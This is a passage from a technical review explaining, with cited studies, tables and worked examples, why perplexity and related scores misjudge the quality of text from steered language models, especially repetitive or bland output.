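| Phrase bank | Joins random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common | 60.7 | 4.63 | 5 of 12 |
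| Independent draws | Draws every token at random from the 64 most common | 99.9 | 3.78 | 2 of 12 |

The periodic generator's text starts with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". It has no grammar, and its true entropy is zero because it is the same every time. Yet its word-count entropy is higher than that of real text, and its perplexity is almost the same. Shorter lists, which repeat more often within the 1,024 tokens, had lower perplexity. Over a range of list lengths, perplexity was between 4.73 and 7.14, well below that of real text, while word-count entropy stayed between 5.18 and 5.64, inside the range of the trained models.

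The trick did not work on other measures. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones, and all four generators scored 0.010 or less on a scale where real text scored 1. Three of four LLM judges, which compared texts in pairs, also ranked all four generators below every trained model. The fourth picked no winner in 93 per cent of its comparisons.

These generators are deliberate attacks, and a steered model is unlikely to generate text from a frequency table. Among the twelve trained models alone, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking of Nemotron, the most decisive judge (1 would mean the same order). Adding the four attacks reduced the correlation to 0.46. The score can thus be informative about ordinary models and still fail badly on unusual ones, which is a concern because strong steering produces unusual models.

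One trained model, CoBit-M, showed a milder version of the failure. It had the lowest perplexity of the twelve, at 19.3, but its samples resembled each other far more than real texts do (0.545 on a measure of overlap, against 0.050). Nine people compared 35-word openings in pairs and placed it tenth of thirteen sources, including real text. Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so small differences in rank mean little.

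Franca and Tong point out that if a measure scores each text separately and averages the results, a generator maximises it by repeating its best-scoring text. Their argument covers LLM judges and human raters as well as perplexity. A rater who sees one text at a time can't notice that a model keeps writing the same one.

In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the same weakness with fluent prose. From 512 real passages, they took the one with the lowest perplexity among those with above-average word-count entropy, and copied it 512 times. The copies scored better than the original 512 passages on both measures, with perplexity falling from 15.14 to 6.43 and average word-count entropy rising from 5.443 to 5.735.

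They also prove that perplexity and average word-count entropy cannot rule out such a collapse. If all texts have the same length, then for any generator there is another that produces at most three different texts and has the same two scores. To see why, plot each text as a point on a graph of average surprisal against word-count entropy. The generator's two scores determine the average of all the points, and that average always lies within a triangle formed by three of them. Scoring more samples would estimate the average more precisely but would not reveal how many different texts the generator produces.

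Two opposite faults can also cancel out in an average. Jiang and colleagues mixed 205 texts that each repeated a passage with 307 texts made of unrelated fragments. Word-count entropy was too low in the repetitive texts and too high in the fragmented ones, so the average was 5.437, almost the same as for real text. The mixture's perplexity was 25 per cent lower than that of real text.

### Measuring the entropy of a steered model

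Word-count entropy differs from the entropy in the identity. It doesn't capture word order, so shuffling a text leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't capture how each word depends on the previous ones or how replies differ from one another.

For real text, the word-count entropy is well above the true entropy. A perplexity of 17.1 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 2.84 nats per token, and entropy can't exceed cross-entropy, so the true entropy is at most 2.84. The word-count entropy is 5.48. Subtracting it from the cross-entropy would give a negative divergence, which is impossible.

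Pynadath and colleagues assume only that word-count entropy and true entropy rank models in the same order, not that the two are equal. They defend this assumption by arguing that word-count entropy approximates an upper limit on true entropy. But a high upper limit doesn't imply high true entropy, and even the approximation fails for the periodic generator, which has the highest word-count entropy in the benchmark and a true entropy of zero.

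A better substitute measures how varied the tokens are at each position across all samples. This measure is zero for a generator that always writes the same text. Franca and Tong tried dividing perplexity by the exponential of this position-wise entropy, and the periodic generator lost its advantage. The mirror generator then beat every trained diffusion model. Copying the first half of a text into the second half cuts the true entropy in half but leaves the variety at each position unchanged, so the correction overstates how varied the samples are.

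One also cannot estimate the entropy of whole texts by counting samples. If all 1,024 samples are different, the estimate is $\log 1024$, or 6.9 nats per text, whether the generator could have produced thousands of texts or billions.

Steered autoregressive models are much easier to measure, because the entropy of the next choice is a direct sum over the model's next-token probabilities. With the reference model's probabilities for the same position, the divergence is another direct sum:

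$$H_t = -\sum_v q_t(v)\log q_t(v), \qquad D_t = \sum_v q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the two models' next-token distributions after the same preceding text. A researcher runs each saved reply through the model twice, once with steering on and once with it off, and averages $H_t$ and $D_t$ over the tokens. Each sum is exact for its position, so the only randomness comes from the choice of replies.

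*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that this position-by-position estimate gives the right divergence on average. The more common estimate averages $\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ over sampled texts $y$, using only the tokens that the model happened to pick. It is also right on average, but its variance is at least as large and, unlike the position-by-position estimate, it can come out negative.

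They tested both on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write positive film reviews. The reference was the same model before that training. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt, and both methods gave a divergence of 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the common estimate and 0.11 for the position-by-position one. With ten samples per prompt, these fell to 0.05 and 0.03. The extra sums add little computation, because the model already computes all the probabilities to pick a token.

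The experiment uses a retrained model, but the proof requires only that both models give next-token probabilities over a shared vocabulary. A steered model and its unsteered version meet that condition, but an external reference with a different tokenizer does not. The same reasoning gives the entropy.

For entropy and divergence to add up to the score, the probabilities $q_t$ must be the ones used for sampling, after any temperature or top-p adjustment. Researchers should also pool tokens across replies or use a fixed window that every reply fills, because the identity holds only approximately if they average each reply separately and the lengths vary.

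Entropy measured this way detects a model that gives the same reply to every prompt, because $H_t$ would be close to zero at every position, even though the model's word-count entropy might look normal. Low entropy is sometimes appropriate, however. A model asked for the capital of France should have almost no uncertainty about the word "Paris", so the useful comparison is with the unsteered model's entropy on the same prompts.

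## Why repetitive and bland text scores well

The score improves whenever the reference model can predict the next word more easily. Repetitive text is easier to predict because the model can copy from earlier in the text, and bland text is easier because its safe phrases appeared many times in the training data. Strong steering can make the steered model repeat itself, and a simple check for repetition will miss blandness.

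### How a loop lowers its own surprisal

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I love oranges. I love". A reference model predicts "oranges" next both because oranges are a plausible thing to love and because the word followed "I love" in the previous sentence. Each further copy of the sentence strengthens the second effect.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) described this feedback in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, a phrase became more probable with each repetition, regardless of its length and even if they had chosen it at random. They also used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods, then scored the passages with the same model. One of the methods, beam search, keeps several candidate texts and extends the most probable ones.

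| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Random sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |

The method that loops most often has a perplexity about eight times lower than human writing.

Xu and colleagues measured how quickly the effect builds up. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then gave it sentences repeated 100 times each. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, but even strings of random tokens became more predictable when repeated.

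Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences repeated up to 200 times. After one copy, the median token already had a probability above 0.9 in every model. After 200 copies, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other tokens combined) ranged from 6 to 18, depending on the model. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975 and a surprisal of 0.0025 nats.

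Chen and Wang also calculated the chance that a model would leave the loop during the next copy. After 200 copies, the median chance was about 10 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.016 per cent for Qwen3-8B. So even for the Llama model, another copy of the sentence adds only about 0.1 nats to the total surprisal, less than any single word of the seawater reply did.

Repetition can give even gibberish a low perplexity. Suppose a gibberish sentence has an average loss of 6 nats per token the first time it appears, 0.5 the second time and 0.05 in every later copy. One copy has a perplexity of 403, while a text of ten copies has a perplexity of 2.0.

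It is often reasonable for a model to predict that repetition will continue, because a text that has already repeated a line four times may well be a song, a log file or a template. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* with an artificial task in which one training example in a thousand looped endlessly. These examples were too rare to change the model's early predictions noticeably, but once the model had started to loop, the probability of another round rose towards 1. In a model trained without them, that probability stayed roughly constant.

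Suppose ordinary texts repeat a sentence with probability 0.1 at each opportunity, and one text in a thousand repeats it forever. An ideal predictor would assign another repeat a probability of 0.10 at the start, 0.18 after two repeats, 0.55 after three and 0.92 after four.

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides the explanations into those based on repetition in the training text and those based on the trained network, including its induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

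Whatever the cause, further training can reverse the tendency. Xu and colleagues trained their model on repeated sentences with a penalty that pushed the probability of each copy towards half that of the previous one. After this training, the probability of a repeated sentence fell rapidly with each copy, and the model's perplexity on human text improved slightly, from 25.68 to 24.33. A reference model trained this way should give loops a bad score, but steering studies generally use models without this training.

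### How strong steering starts a loop

Without steering, current models seldom loop in ordinary prose. At the developers' recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's prose and 7 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. For structured output such as tables and lists, they found loops in 21 per cent of Qwen's and 16 per cent of Llama's.

Strong steering raises the probability of the same few words at every position, so a steered model is likely to use one of them twice in quick succession. The model's tendency to copy earlier words then adds to the effect of steering. Suppose the unsteered model gives "sea" a probability of 1 per cent, and that steering and an earlier use of the word each add 3 to the log-odds. Either one alone raises the probability to 17 per cent, but together they raise it to 80 per cent.

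The reference model runs without steering, but it is given the same repeated text. After a few copies, it also predicts the next one with high confidence, so it assigns low probability only to the start of the loop. In the later copies, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token, so the entropy and the divergence are both close to zero. Measuring the divergence at each position therefore doesn't detect the loop either, but measuring the entropy does.

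Sampling only from the most likely tokens makes loops harder to leave. Chen and Wang prove that, for top-p settings above 0.5, the sampler discards every alternative once the probability of the loop's next token reaches the top-p value. If this happens at every position in the loop, the model can't get out. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of their test passages, depending on the model, were stuck in this way during the last ten copies, compared with none when no tokens were discarded. Macocco and colleagues set top-p to 0.6, so in their experiments a probability of 0.6 was enough to rule out every alternative.

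Macocco and colleagues observed such loops when they steered the base version of SmolLM3-3B towards carrots. It wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Steering mostly had little effect on what the instruction-tuned versions of their models wrote. They did not test what causes the loops, so the explanation above combines their observation with experiments on unsteered models.

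*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) offers a partial parallel from speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. In both models tested, more insertions led to more repeats. Steering changes activations instead of inserting words, but it too can put a word into the output that the conversation did not call for.

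### Five scored texts

In an appendix, Macocco and colleagues list five generated texts with each text's perplexity under OLMo2-13B and its embedding similarity to the word "carrot". Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meanings of the word and the text. A value near 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
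| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.600 |
| A plain passage about the root of the plant and the beta-carotene in carrots | 5.15 | 0.542 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and its population in 2011 | 14.41 | −0.001 |
| A literary sentence about a young rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.224 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity of the five, although it isn't grammatical. It also has a higher similarity to "carrot" than the plain passage, so a researcher looking for low perplexity and high similarity would prefer the loop.

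The loop scores only slightly better than the plain passage, at 1.46 nats per token against 1.64. With only six copies, the odd first one still raises the average a lot. If six more copies added almost no surprisal, the average would halve and the perplexity would drop to about 2.1.

The question has by far the worst score, though its grammar is correct. Macocco and colleagues point out that "carrot" is an unusual word after "the sound of the", and that a new word has a larger effect in a short sentence. They attribute the higher perplexity of the London and rabbit sentences to richer vocabulary and more complex structure.

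Five examples are too few to estimate how often perplexity is misleading, but across all their experiments Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and an LLM judge's fluency ratings.

The plain passage doesn't repeat, but it scores almost as well as the loop because its words and sentence structure are simple.

### Bland text without repetition

Here is an invented reply to the question about the coffee stain: "There are many different ways to remove a stain, and the best method will depend on your specific situation." It is grammatical and relevant but unhelpful. Its 19 words are all different, so its type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total, is 1, the highest possible value. The reply would pass a repetition check, and a reference model would probably predict most of its words easily.

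Safe phrases are probable because they fit many situations. Suppose 40 per cent of replies to a question start with the same stock opening, and the other 60 per cent use 600 specific openings equally often. The stock opening has a surprisal of 0.9 nats, and each specific one has a surprisal of 6.9. The stock opening is far more probable than any single specific opening, even though most replies start with a specific one.

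Holtzman and colleagues showed how low perplexity can be in text that rarely gets stuck in repetitive loops. They used top-k sampling, which draws each token from the $k$ most probable ones.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-k, $k$ = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Top-k, $k$ = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, $k$ = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |

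Reducing $k$ from 640 to 40 halved the perplexity, and fewer than one passage in a hundred ended in a loop. The passages also shared more wording with each other than human texts do (0.39 against 0.31 on Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap). Holtzman and colleagues warn that a small $k$ can produce bland or generic text. Text can therefore be much more predictable than human writing without looping, though these figures don't prove that readers would find the passages dull.

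Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of each word in human text rarely stays high for several words in a row, because writers keep moving to less predictable and more informative words. They suggest that this happens because people avoid stating the obvious, a basic feature of communication described by the philosopher Paul Grice. If they are right, a better reference model won't solve the problem, since good writing will still be less predictable than the safest possible text.

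Steering can also make text bland. A vector for caution might make a model answer more questions with general remarks or polite refusals. Macocco and colleagues report such a refusal from an unsteered model. When asked to tell a secret, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B replied, "I don't have secrets to share." A reference model with the same habit would give that reply a high probability. Steering that makes a model more evasive could therefore improve its score.

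### Tests with planted errors

Researchers knew about several of these weaknesses before steering became common. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged good text and checked whether its scores on automatic metrics got worse. To test perplexity, they used GPT-2 Large to score 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each.

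In one test they replaced the paragraphs with common four-token phrases in random order.

| Text | Perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 25.64 | 1.9% |
| Random draws from the 100 most common phrases | 18.16 | 12.0% |
| Random draws from the 50 most common phrases | 11.64 | 19.9% |
| Random draws from the 10 most common phrases | 4.46 | 53.9% |

Text drawn from only ten phrases repeats itself constantly. Using 100 phrases makes it far less repetitive, but the meaningless text still scores better than the real paragraphs. He et al. found that the individual probabilities were highest towards the end of each phrase, where the words are easy to predict even if the start of the phrase may not have been.

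He and colleagues also tested a form of perplexity based on RoBERTa, a model that predicts each word from the words on both sides. The random phrases scored better than real text on this metric when there were 10 or 50 of them, but not when there were 100.

In another test, He and colleagues checked whether a model's scores are biased towards text from closely related models. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, had them continue passages, and scored the continuations with the original versions.

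| Scoring model | Text from the small model | Text from the medium model | Text from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21.08 | 24.35 | 24.36 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.20 | 17.48 | 19.06 |
| GPT-2 Large | 22.87 | 18.56 | 15.04 |

Each scoring model gave the lowest perplexity to text generated by a model of its own size. A separate model, OPT-2.7B, ranked the large model's text first and the small model's last, as one would expect. He et al. therefore advise against using the same model for generation and scoring. Steering studies often deliberately use the same model for both. This is reasonable for comparing steering strengths on one model, but the bias could distort comparisons between models.

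Perplexity did better on many ordinary errors. For example, its score worsened when the researchers cut off the end of a text or switched sentences around. They recommend using it alongside a version of MAUVE that missed the switched sentences. But a metric passed these tests if its average score worsened by any amount, even one too small to notice in practice.

### One error in a long text

Suppose a 500-token reply to the coffee-stain question has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.2 nats per token. If we replace "dish soap" with "gravy", and "gravy" scores 9 nats, the reply's perplexity rises from 3.32 to 3.37. In a 20-token reply with the same starting average, the change would raise perplexity to 4.90. The advice is equally bad in both replies, but the error barely changes the average in the longer one.

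In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme result of this kind for a copying task. A model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and must copy the string. Its log-perplexity on a string is the average surprisal of the correct bits as the model continues from its own output.

Suppose there is an endless bitstring of which the model can copy every opening stretch, however long, and that it always gives the correct next bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below one half. Then for any margin $\epsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ that the model copies wrongly, even though

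$$\text{log-perplexity}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model assigns probability 1 to the original string, $\gamma$ is zero, and the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches zero, the best possible value.

The proof changes one bit of the original string. An earlier theorem shows that a transformer gives almost the same probabilities for two inputs if they have the same length and last symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One bit is a tiny fraction of a very long string, so the model writes out the original string again and gets the changed bit wrong. That bit can add only a limited amount of surprisal, which the average divides by $N$.

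For instance, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each bit of the original string and 0.01 to the changed bit. The average surprisal is 0.47 nats for a string of 10 bits and 0.015 nats for a string of 1,000, although the model has failed to copy either string.

The theorem assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, and that its method of representing word positions satisfies a mathematical condition, as most common methods do. It also assumes that the model always picks the more probable bit and that its probabilities never fall to zero. When the model samples at random instead, a similar conclusion holds only if the string is long enough and the model is unlikely to pick the less probable bit anywhere in it.

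Veličković and colleagues tested the result on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model. They compared a string of zeros with one that was identical except for a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the model's probabilities and log-perplexities for the two became more alike, and the chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early.

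This theorem is about a model's wrong predictions on a task with a known right answer. A reference model scores text that another model, or a steered version of itself, has already written, and there is usually no single right answer. The theorem therefore applies to steered text only by analogy. Both cases use an average, which Veličković and colleagues identify as the main source of their result. If steering drops a single "not" from a long, otherwise fluent reply, the average score may hardly change, even though the reply now gives the opposite advice.

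## Why natural text can score badly

Steering makes a model write things it would otherwise rarely write, so even a good steered reply should contain some words to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. The minimum of 6.9 nats for making every reply mention the sea, when few did before, is 0.69 nats per word in a ten-word reply, enough to double the perplexity if entropy stays the same. A researcher who treats every rise in the score as damage may therefore reject steering that works.

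### Intended change and damage

Here are two invented replies to the coffee-stain question, with made-up surprisals in nats. Each word counts as one token.

| Sea reference | Surprisal | Broken grammar | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse | 0.7 | Rinse | 0.7 |
| it | 1.2 | it | 1.2 |
| in | 0.5 | with | 1.1 |
| cold | 0.3 | in | 3.5 |
| water | 0.1 | cold | 1.0 |
| as | 3.0 | waters | 3.2 |
| sailors | 8.0 | the | 2.3 |
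| rinse | 1.5 | stain | 1.2 |
| off | 0.7 | is | 2.3 |
| brine | 4.0 | rub | 3.5 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **Average** | **2.0** |

Both replies have a perplexity of 7.4. In the first, "sailors" and "brine" account for 12 of the 20 nats of surprisal, and the other eight words average 1.0. In the second, no word exceeds 3.5 nats, and the surprisal comes from errors throughout the sentence.

Unlike the average, the individual surprisals distinguish the two replies. Someone still has to read the words, because a single wrong one, such as "gravy" in place of "dish soap", also produces one high value in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

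### Telling the reference model about the target trait

One remedy is to add the target trait to the reference model's prompt, which here means telling it to mention the sea. Suppose the reference model then mentions the sea in nine replies out of ten, up from one in a thousand, and otherwise answers as before. Replies that mention the sea become 900 times as probable, which lowers the total surprisal of each by $\log 900$, or 6.8 nats. Replies that don't mention it become a tenth as probable, which adds 2.3 nats.

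| Ten-word reply | Average without the instruction | Average with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Good grammar, mentions the sea | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Broken grammar, no sea | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| Good grammar, no sea | 0.80 | 1.03 |

The instruction separates the first two replies, but it also worsens the score of the third, even though nothing is wrong with that reply's prose. The score now measures agreement with the instruction as well as naturalness. The score can also favour one way of expressing the trait. If the instruction makes "Ahoy!" likely under the reference model, a passing remark about sailors may still score badly.

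Herbster and colleagues used this remedy when they scored honesty-steered answers under an honest system prompt. On Qwen3.6-27B, an LLM judge rated the answers from their two selective methods 92 and 93 out of 100 for coherence, but the answers' cross-entropy stayed close to that of the unsteered dishonest answers. The same judge gave the steered answers 66 and 54 for honesty, compared with 94 for the honest baseline. Some of the excess surprisal therefore probably comes from remaining dishonesty in the answers rather than from how they are written.

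### Names, new topics and literary style

The reference model will assign a lower likelihood to a reply that recommends a particular dry cleaner by name than to one that recommends "a local dry cleaner", although the first is more useful. The name lowers the score only the first time it appears, because the reference model can copy it from the context afterwards. In a reply that names six shops, each name lowers the score once.

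Good prose can have high surprisal throughout. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) compares a text's average surprisal with the average expected from the scoring model's probabilities at each position. When GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B each scored text they had generated, the average stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. An excerpt from a 2025 *Harper's Magazine* article was several standard deviations above the expected value under Llama 3.1 8B. The article is newer than the model, so its subject, as well as its style, may have raised its surprisal.

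Texts with a strong literary reputation also tend to have higher perplexity. In *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024), canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexities, while bestsellers and books with high reader ratings were below average. *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs* (2024) reports elevated perplexity for classical Chinese poems labelled as good and for a school of poetry known for unconventional expressions. Very widely known texts can have remarkably low perplexity, probably because the model saw them often in training. Steering towards a literary style should therefore usually raise perplexity even when it succeeds, although the reader ratings show that high perplexity is not itself a sign of quality.

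Macocco and colleagues saw this in models they had fine-tuned, not steered, to write about a concept. When asked to describe a sound, a model whose concept was socks wrote about rustling fabric "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

### Short responses

Perplexity is unstable for short texts, such as the seven-word carrot question, which scored 50.31. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Passages under 25 tokens had widely scattered perplexities, mostly between 100 and 1,000. Scores became fairly stable above about 100 tokens.

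One of their examples concerns the emperor Nero. A 17-token sentence about rulings that pleased the lower class had a perplexity of 77.3, and a 10-token sentence about Nero's obsession with popularity had 187.9. Joined, they had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone. If the first sentence kept its own score, the second must have dropped from 187.9 to about 40 when scored after the first. Its wording hadn't changed, but the first sentence had already introduced the name and the subject.

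Punctuation affects perplexity more than it should. When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from each passage, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280, with the largest changes in short passages. A left-to-right model gives the earlier words the same probabilities with or without that mark, so the rise comes from dropping an easily predicted token from the average. For example, three words at 5 nats each and a full stop at 1 nat have a perplexity of 55, while the three words alone have a perplexity of 148. A few extreme passages also inflate the reported averages, since the standard deviation for the intact passages was 1,009.

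A steering method that makes replies shorter can therefore worsen the score without harming the prose.

### One model behind an average

Outliers can also distort a comparison across models. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered four models with random vectors, without a target trait, so that their text would carry a hidden signature identifying the model that wrote it. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations, perplexity rose by an average of 26.72 per cent.

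| Model | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.12 | 17.99 | +122% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.92 | 7.26 | +5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 5.79 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.49 | 6.85 | −19% |

Without Ministral, perplexity would have fallen by about 5 per cent on average. Ministral's perplexity rose by only 10 per cent when it continued news articles, so the jump is specific to one model on one task.

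Ardoin and colleagues read the Ministral output and found no disruption of its meaning, which they take as further evidence that perplexity is a poor measure of quality. They treat perplexity mainly as a measure of how far the text has shifted from the base model. But other measures suggest that steering did some harm. Ministral's ELI5 score on a separate quality classifier fell from 0.55 to 0.48, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 74.2 to 70.1 per cent, a larger drop than for any Llama model. The classifier also has faults, such as penalising certain formatting regardless of content. Steering most likely damaged Ministral somewhat, but by much less than a doubled perplexity suggests.

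Sampling may have contributed, because Ardoin and colleagues steered with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) found that a penalty of 1.10 raised average perplexity from 38 to 222 for unsteered Llama-3.2-3B. If the unsteered Ministral text had no such penalty, part of the increase may come from the penalty rather than the vector. The small changes in the Llama models show that the penalty doesn't always have a large effect.

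### A reference model weaker than the writer

Natural text can score badly if the external reference model is less capable than the model that wrote it. Suppose a reply correctly states that 17 times 23 is 391. A strong model might give "391" a probability of 0.99, which is a surprisal of 0.01 nats, while a weak model that is poor at arithmetic might give it 0.1, which is a surprisal of 2.3 nats.

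*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) measures the average surprisal of worked solutions from various models under the smaller "student" models that will learn from them. Solutions with low surprisal did not improve the students' reasoning, and those with very high surprisal also did poorly. Solutions in between worked better. Usefulness for training is different from naturalness, but the result shows that text a weaker model predicts more easily can be less useful for training it.

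A stronger reference model avoids this error but not the others. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) altered models' activations and scored the output with Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model than those under study. Perplexity still disagreed with a separate measure of coherence, and the paper attributes the disagreement mainly to repetitive text.

High surprisal also need not mean that the weaker model would never write the token. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Qwen3-8B to score reasoning by the larger Qwen3-Max, points out that a sentence can often start in many ways, so its first token tends to have high surprisal. The paper therefore measures how far each surprisal is from its expected value, in standard deviations:

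$$z_t = \frac{s_t - H_t}{\sqrt{V_t}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the token's surprisal, $H_t$ is the entropy of the scoring model's prediction, and $V_t$ is the variance of the surprisal under that prediction. A surprisal of 5 nats is unremarkable where $H_t$ is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2, since $z_t$ is 0.25. The same surprisal gives a $z_t$ of 4.5 where $H_t$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.

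### Surprise from an unseen question

Scoring replies without their prompts can erase or reverse a difference between two sets of texts. Ardoin and colleagues had models summarise 8,192 BBC news articles and tested whether each model gave its own summaries a lower perplexity than the human-written ones. With the prompt and article in the context, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own summary the lower perplexity in 99 per cent of random pairings. Without them, the figure was 48 per cent, which is about chance. For Ministral, the figure fell from nearly 100 to 32 per cent, so the human summaries usually scored better, perhaps because Ministral had seen some of them in training.

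Detectors of machine-written text routinely face this problem because they rarely have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A model that scores the reply without the request gives it a very low probability, even though the reply is unsurprising to anyone who has read the request.

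Their detector, Binoculars, divides the surprisal of the text by the surprisal one would expect if another language model chose each next token:

$$B = \frac{-\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_v r_t(v)\log p_t(v)}$$

The numerator adds up the surprisal of the actual tokens $y_t$ under the scoring model $p$. For the denominator, a second model $r$ assigns a probability to every possible next token $v$ at each position in the same text. Weighting each token's surprisal under $p$ by its probability under $r$ gives the expected surprisal at that position. The two models must share a tokenizer. Hans and colleagues use two versions of Falcon-7B, one of them instruction-tuned.

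GPT-4's capybara reply had an average surprisal of 2.20, above the mean for both human and machine text, so a detector based on perplexity alone would mistake it for human writing. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected surprisal of about 3.0. The subject made the text hard for any model to predict, but the actual words were less surprising than expected. Hans and colleagues classify texts that score below 0.901 as machine-written, so Binoculars identified the reply correctly. It also worked on unusual styles. When they instructed Llama-2-13B-chat to write like a pirate, the share of its text that Binoculars detected fell by only 1 per cent.

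For steered text, the ratio would adjust for an odd subject but still be high for nonsense, since random tokens averaged about 1.35. But a lower ratio means that text is more typical of a language model, not that it is better. Human writing averages around 1, and the US Constitution scores 0.76 because models have largely memorised it. An unusual word also raises the ratio, even when it is the intended result of steering. If the expected surprisal just before "sailors" is 2.5 nats, the word's actual surprisal of 8 nats is more than three times the expected amount.

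The ratio also depends on how the text was sampled. Dubois and colleagues tested Binoculars with two Llama-3.2-3B models on text generated by one of them. At a temperature of 0.9, human text had the higher score in 94 per cent of random pairings with machine text. At 1.1 this fell to 2 per cent, and with a repetition penalty of only 1.05 it was 7 per cent. Detection also tended to be worse where the two scoring models disagreed more about the next token. A researcher who compares the ratio before and after steering therefore has to keep the sampling settings the same, as with perplexity.

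## Agreement with human ratings

Repetitive loops can have lower perplexity than good literary prose, so quality can't simply rise or fall with likelihood. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had people rate text across the whole range of likelihood, from gibberish to loops.

### The likelihood trap

Researchers gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations with widely varying likelihoods under the same model. A pool of 146 crowdworkers, about a quarter of those who took a qualifying test, rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

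The average rating rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. For a 30-token text, −58 is an average surprisal of 1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of 6.9. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues call this pattern the likelihood trap. They illustrate it with continuations of two openings, one about the Atlanta Falcons football team and one about a company's phone menu.

| Opening | Continuation | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
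|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | Strings of letters and fragments of names | −229 | 2,070 |
| Phone menu | A reasonable complaint about the company | −86 | 17.6 |
| Football | A reasonable report on the team | −74 | 11.8 |
| Phone menu | A few words, then the opening again | −23 | 2.2 |
| Football | A few words, then the opening again | −14 | 1.6 |

Both repetitive continuations copy the opening and hardly repeat themselves otherwise. A type-token ratio computed on the continuation alone would therefore miss the fault.

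The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each point on the curve averages the ratings of only five continuations, and raters often disagreed. In a follow-up, five raters per task judged which of two continuations was better, and their agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

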